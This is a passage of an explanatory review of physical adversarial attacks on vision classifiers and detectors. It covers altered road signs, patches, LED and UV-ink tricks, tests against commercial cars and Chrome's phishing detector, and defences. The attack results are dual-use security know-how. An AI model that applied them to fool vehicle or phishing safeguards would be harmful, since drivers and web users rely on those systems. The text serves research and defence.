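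An attacker who can choose the picture does better with FGSM. When the researchers used only pictures on which the digital attack had already caused a confident mistake, Inception-v3 correctly classified 5.1% of the photographs under FGSM and 87.5% under the least-likely-class attack.

These attacks were not designed to survive printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures, a newer phone and attacks adapted for printing. Ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations no longer worked after printing, but the adapted versions often reduced accuracy to zero. Six pictures are too few to say why FGSM did so much worse than in 2016. Both experiments used flat prints that filled the cropped picture, which makes the attack much easier than it would be on a roadside sign.

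### Altered road signs

Eykholt and colleagues designed changes to real road signs that would fool a classifier from many positions. Like attacks that average gradients over random transformations, their method searches for one change that succeeds on average over many views of the sign, including real photographs. They built two sign classifiers and used their weights in the attack. The classifier for US signs had 91% accuracy, and the one mainly for German signs had 95.7%.

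They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For some signs they also filmed the approach from a car at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame. The table counts only classifications that matched the attacker's target class.

| Change | Classifier | Wanted class | Photographs | Video frames |
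|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | US | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | US | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | US | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | – |
| Poster of a right-turn sign | US | Stop | 11 of 15 | – |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | German | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

Each row describes one altered sign, so the 15 photographs show how well that sign works from different positions, but not how often the method would produce a working sign. Some successes were narrow. From one position, the US classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers a 0.37 probability of being "speed limit 45" and a 0.31 probability of being "stop".

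The researchers also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped more randomly, the abstract stickers produced the target class in 70% of cases on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still gave a wrong answer of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a whole scene, rather than a classifier of closely cropped signs. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on pictures and videos from an early version of the road-sign study. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argue that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's box also rarely fits the sign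 exactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time.

This was a transfer test, because the signs had been designed to fool other networks. It doesn't show that detectors resist attacks made for them, and Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown such an attack. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their method fooled YOLO. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras and other sensors, describes another later attack, ShapeShifter, which made Faster R-CNN consistently mistake stop signs for other objects under physical conditions.

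### Adversarial patches

A patch is a printed picture that an attacker can put next to an object without touching the object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made patches that push a classifier towards one chosen class, such as "toaster", whatever else is in view. The patch may have any colours, so it far exceeds the usual ℓ∞ budget, but it covers only part of the image.

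Most of the evidence comes from digital tests. Brown and colleagues inserted patches at random places in 400 ImageNet pictures for each patch size. Patches made using four networks also fooled a fifth, though they had to be fairly large to do so reliably. A photograph of a real toaster, inserted in place of a patch, worked much less well.

The physical test was a tabletop demonstration, with no count of trials. The VGG16 network classified an image of a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence, then as "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed patch lay beside them. The researchers also tried the patch on a commercial image-recognition phone app, which they had not designed it for. It had some effect, but only when it took up a large part of the picture.

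Brown and colleagues argue that the attack works because a classifier must name a single object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. They therefore expected a detector to report an extra toaster and still find everything else. Later patches, however, hid objects from detectors. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from YOLO, and others that hid pedestrians from infrared detectors.

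### Light, ink and camouflage

Newer attacks often leave a sign looking normal to people. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) lit signs with LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image line by line, so the flicker appears as stripes. In tests with real equipment, the sign-recognition system misclassified the sign in up to 94% of frames as the vehicle passed. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes ink that shows up only under ultraviolet light. It reports a success rate of at least 96.72% against each of five common defences.

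Gupta and Passerone list similar tests with natural light and headlights. In one, a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier labelled the sign as 80 km/h. In another, reflective patches caused mistakes only at night, when a car's headlights lit them.

Attacks often have a lower success rate on physical objects than in simulation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested vehicle camouflage on a 1:18 scale model from various angles and distances. The camouflage succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of detector, which was a lower rate than in the simulator used to design it. A full-sized car outdoors would be a harder test.

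### Tests on commercial cars

Researchers know how the models in their own experiments work, but car makers keep their sign-recognition systems secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. For several years, the evidence on commercial systems came from tests of single cars such as this.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to stop four car models from recognising stop signs and 25 mph signs. The cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands that sell widely in the US. One car supports both kinds of sign and the others support one each, which gives five pairs of car and sign. For each pair they tried three published attacks, RP2 (the method of Eykholt and colleagues) and the later SIB and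 FTE, designed on two different substitute detectors. They drove past every altered sign three times at 5 mph, in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

| Attack | Published transfer rate | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two attacks succeeded, each in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The published success rates did not predict these results, because the attack with the highest rate never worked, although it had fooled an unidentified commercial car in its designers' own tests.

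Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the cars' memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there were six such moments and the attack had an independent 90% chance at each, it would succeed only 53% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign needs only one detection, so with an independent 10% chance at each of the six moments, it would succeed 47% of the time.

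They then reprinted the attacks, tested them outdoors on academic detectors, and calculated how often the attacks would hide a stop sign from a system with this kind of memory. In the white-box columns, the attack targeted the detector used in the test. The transfer columns average over six other detectors.

| Attack | White-box, average over distances | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average over distances | Transfer, with memory |
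|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Memory thus makes hiding a sign much harder, and the calculated transfer rates are closer than the published ones to the 6.67% measured on the cars. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks, while the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the secret models and the substitutes probably matter too. The makers' training methods might also matter, because perturbations made on ordinary networks transfer poorly to adversarially trained ones. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the cars' models had such training.

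The tests have other limits. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, so a single failed combination is weak evidence, although 28 of them together are stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the US market, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only four models. They also tested only attacks that hide signs. The low success rate on the cars is weak evidence about attacks that create false signs, because they calculate that SIB's version of that attack would succeed 64.2% of the time when transferred to a detector with memory, about five times as often as its hiding attack.

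A mistake by one component doesn't always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that hid objects more than 70% of the time had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control. But it also cites a case in which patches on the road surface made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

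### Chrome's phishing detector

An attack on software can avoid most of these physical obstacles. Google's Chrome browser checks for phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, partly by their appearance. It takes a screenshot, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it again and passes it to a neural network that produces one score for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing. Miao, Feng and colleagues, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), collected 135 real phishing pages that this network recognised and altered their appearance slightly. All 135 then evaded the network and still looked convincing to people.

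The contrast with the cars arises mainly because the attackers knew more about the model. The network is part of a program that anyone can download, so Miao and colleagues could study its weights and exact preprocessing. They also controlled the page directly, without a printer or camera in between. Secrecy gave the car makers' models some protection, but a company that installs its classifier on every user's computer should expect white-box attacks.

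Chrome has two other phishing checks besides the image classifier. One is a classifier that examines the page's address, structure and words, and Miao and colleagues report that an older technique still defeats it. The other is a list of known phishing addresses, so Chrome may still block a page that fools both classifiers once the page's address has been added.

### What real attackers do

Such tests show what a skilled attacker could do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues used help from large companies to study what attackers actually do. The work includes three case studies and screenshots of 100 phishing pages that the researchers call evasive. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed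 gradients.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeats this conclusion for systems that detect network intrusions. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the point and adds no new observations. It does give a plausible reason, that attackers have simpler options, such as blind changes that require neither knowledge of the model nor queries to it.

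The lack of reports is some evidence that gradient attacks were not common in the cases companies had examined by 2023, but much weaker evidence that they never happened. A successful evasion triggers no alert, so defenders learn of it only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the attack. A misread sign may look like an ordinary error, and a company may have reasons not to publish what it finds. Past reports also don't show what attackers will do if the simple tricks stop working, or if coding agents make gradient attacks as easy as those tricks.

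Defenders should test against simple changes as well as optimised ones. A phishing detector that withstands PGD at 8/255 but fails when someone moves a logo would offer little protection against the attackers seen so far.

### Adversarial training outside the benchmark

Training with a small ℓ∞ budget doesn't prepare a network for patches, which change fewer pixels by much larger amounts. The defender can train on patches instead. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) did this by repeatedly computing perturbations that each fool the network on many images and adding them to the training data. It reports that the resulting networks were significantly more robust to patches on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than ordinarily trained ones. In the CIFAR-100 test, the patch's diameter was 0.4 times the image's width, so it covered about an eighth of the image.

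This is evidence that patch training works against universal patches inserted digitally. An attacker could also optimise a patch for one scene, which would probably be harder to resist. The experiments involved no printed patches or cameras.

Gupta and Passerone warn that adversarial training and methods that clean the input, when used to defend vehicles, generally reduce accuracy on normal images and slow down predictions, which matters in a moving car. The benchmark results also show the loss of accuracy. The delay should come mainly from cleaning the input, since adversarial training changes a network's weights and adds no work at prediction time unless the defender also chooses a larger network.

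Miao and colleagues tried two lightweight defences on Chrome's classifier, and the improved network recognised most of the altered pages again. This result is encouraging, but those pages had been made to fool the original network. A company that retrains on the evasions it collects can expect to stop attackers who reuse an old trick but, as with any one-off retraining, not those who attack the new network.

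Wang and colleagues left defences for cars to future work, but their finding that cars remember detected signs suggests that even modest robustness could help against attacks that hide signs. If a detector had a 20% chance of resisting such an attack each time, independently of the other times, a car with ten chances to see the sign would register it 89% of the time. The same memory makes false signs harder to stop, because the detector would have to reject them every time.
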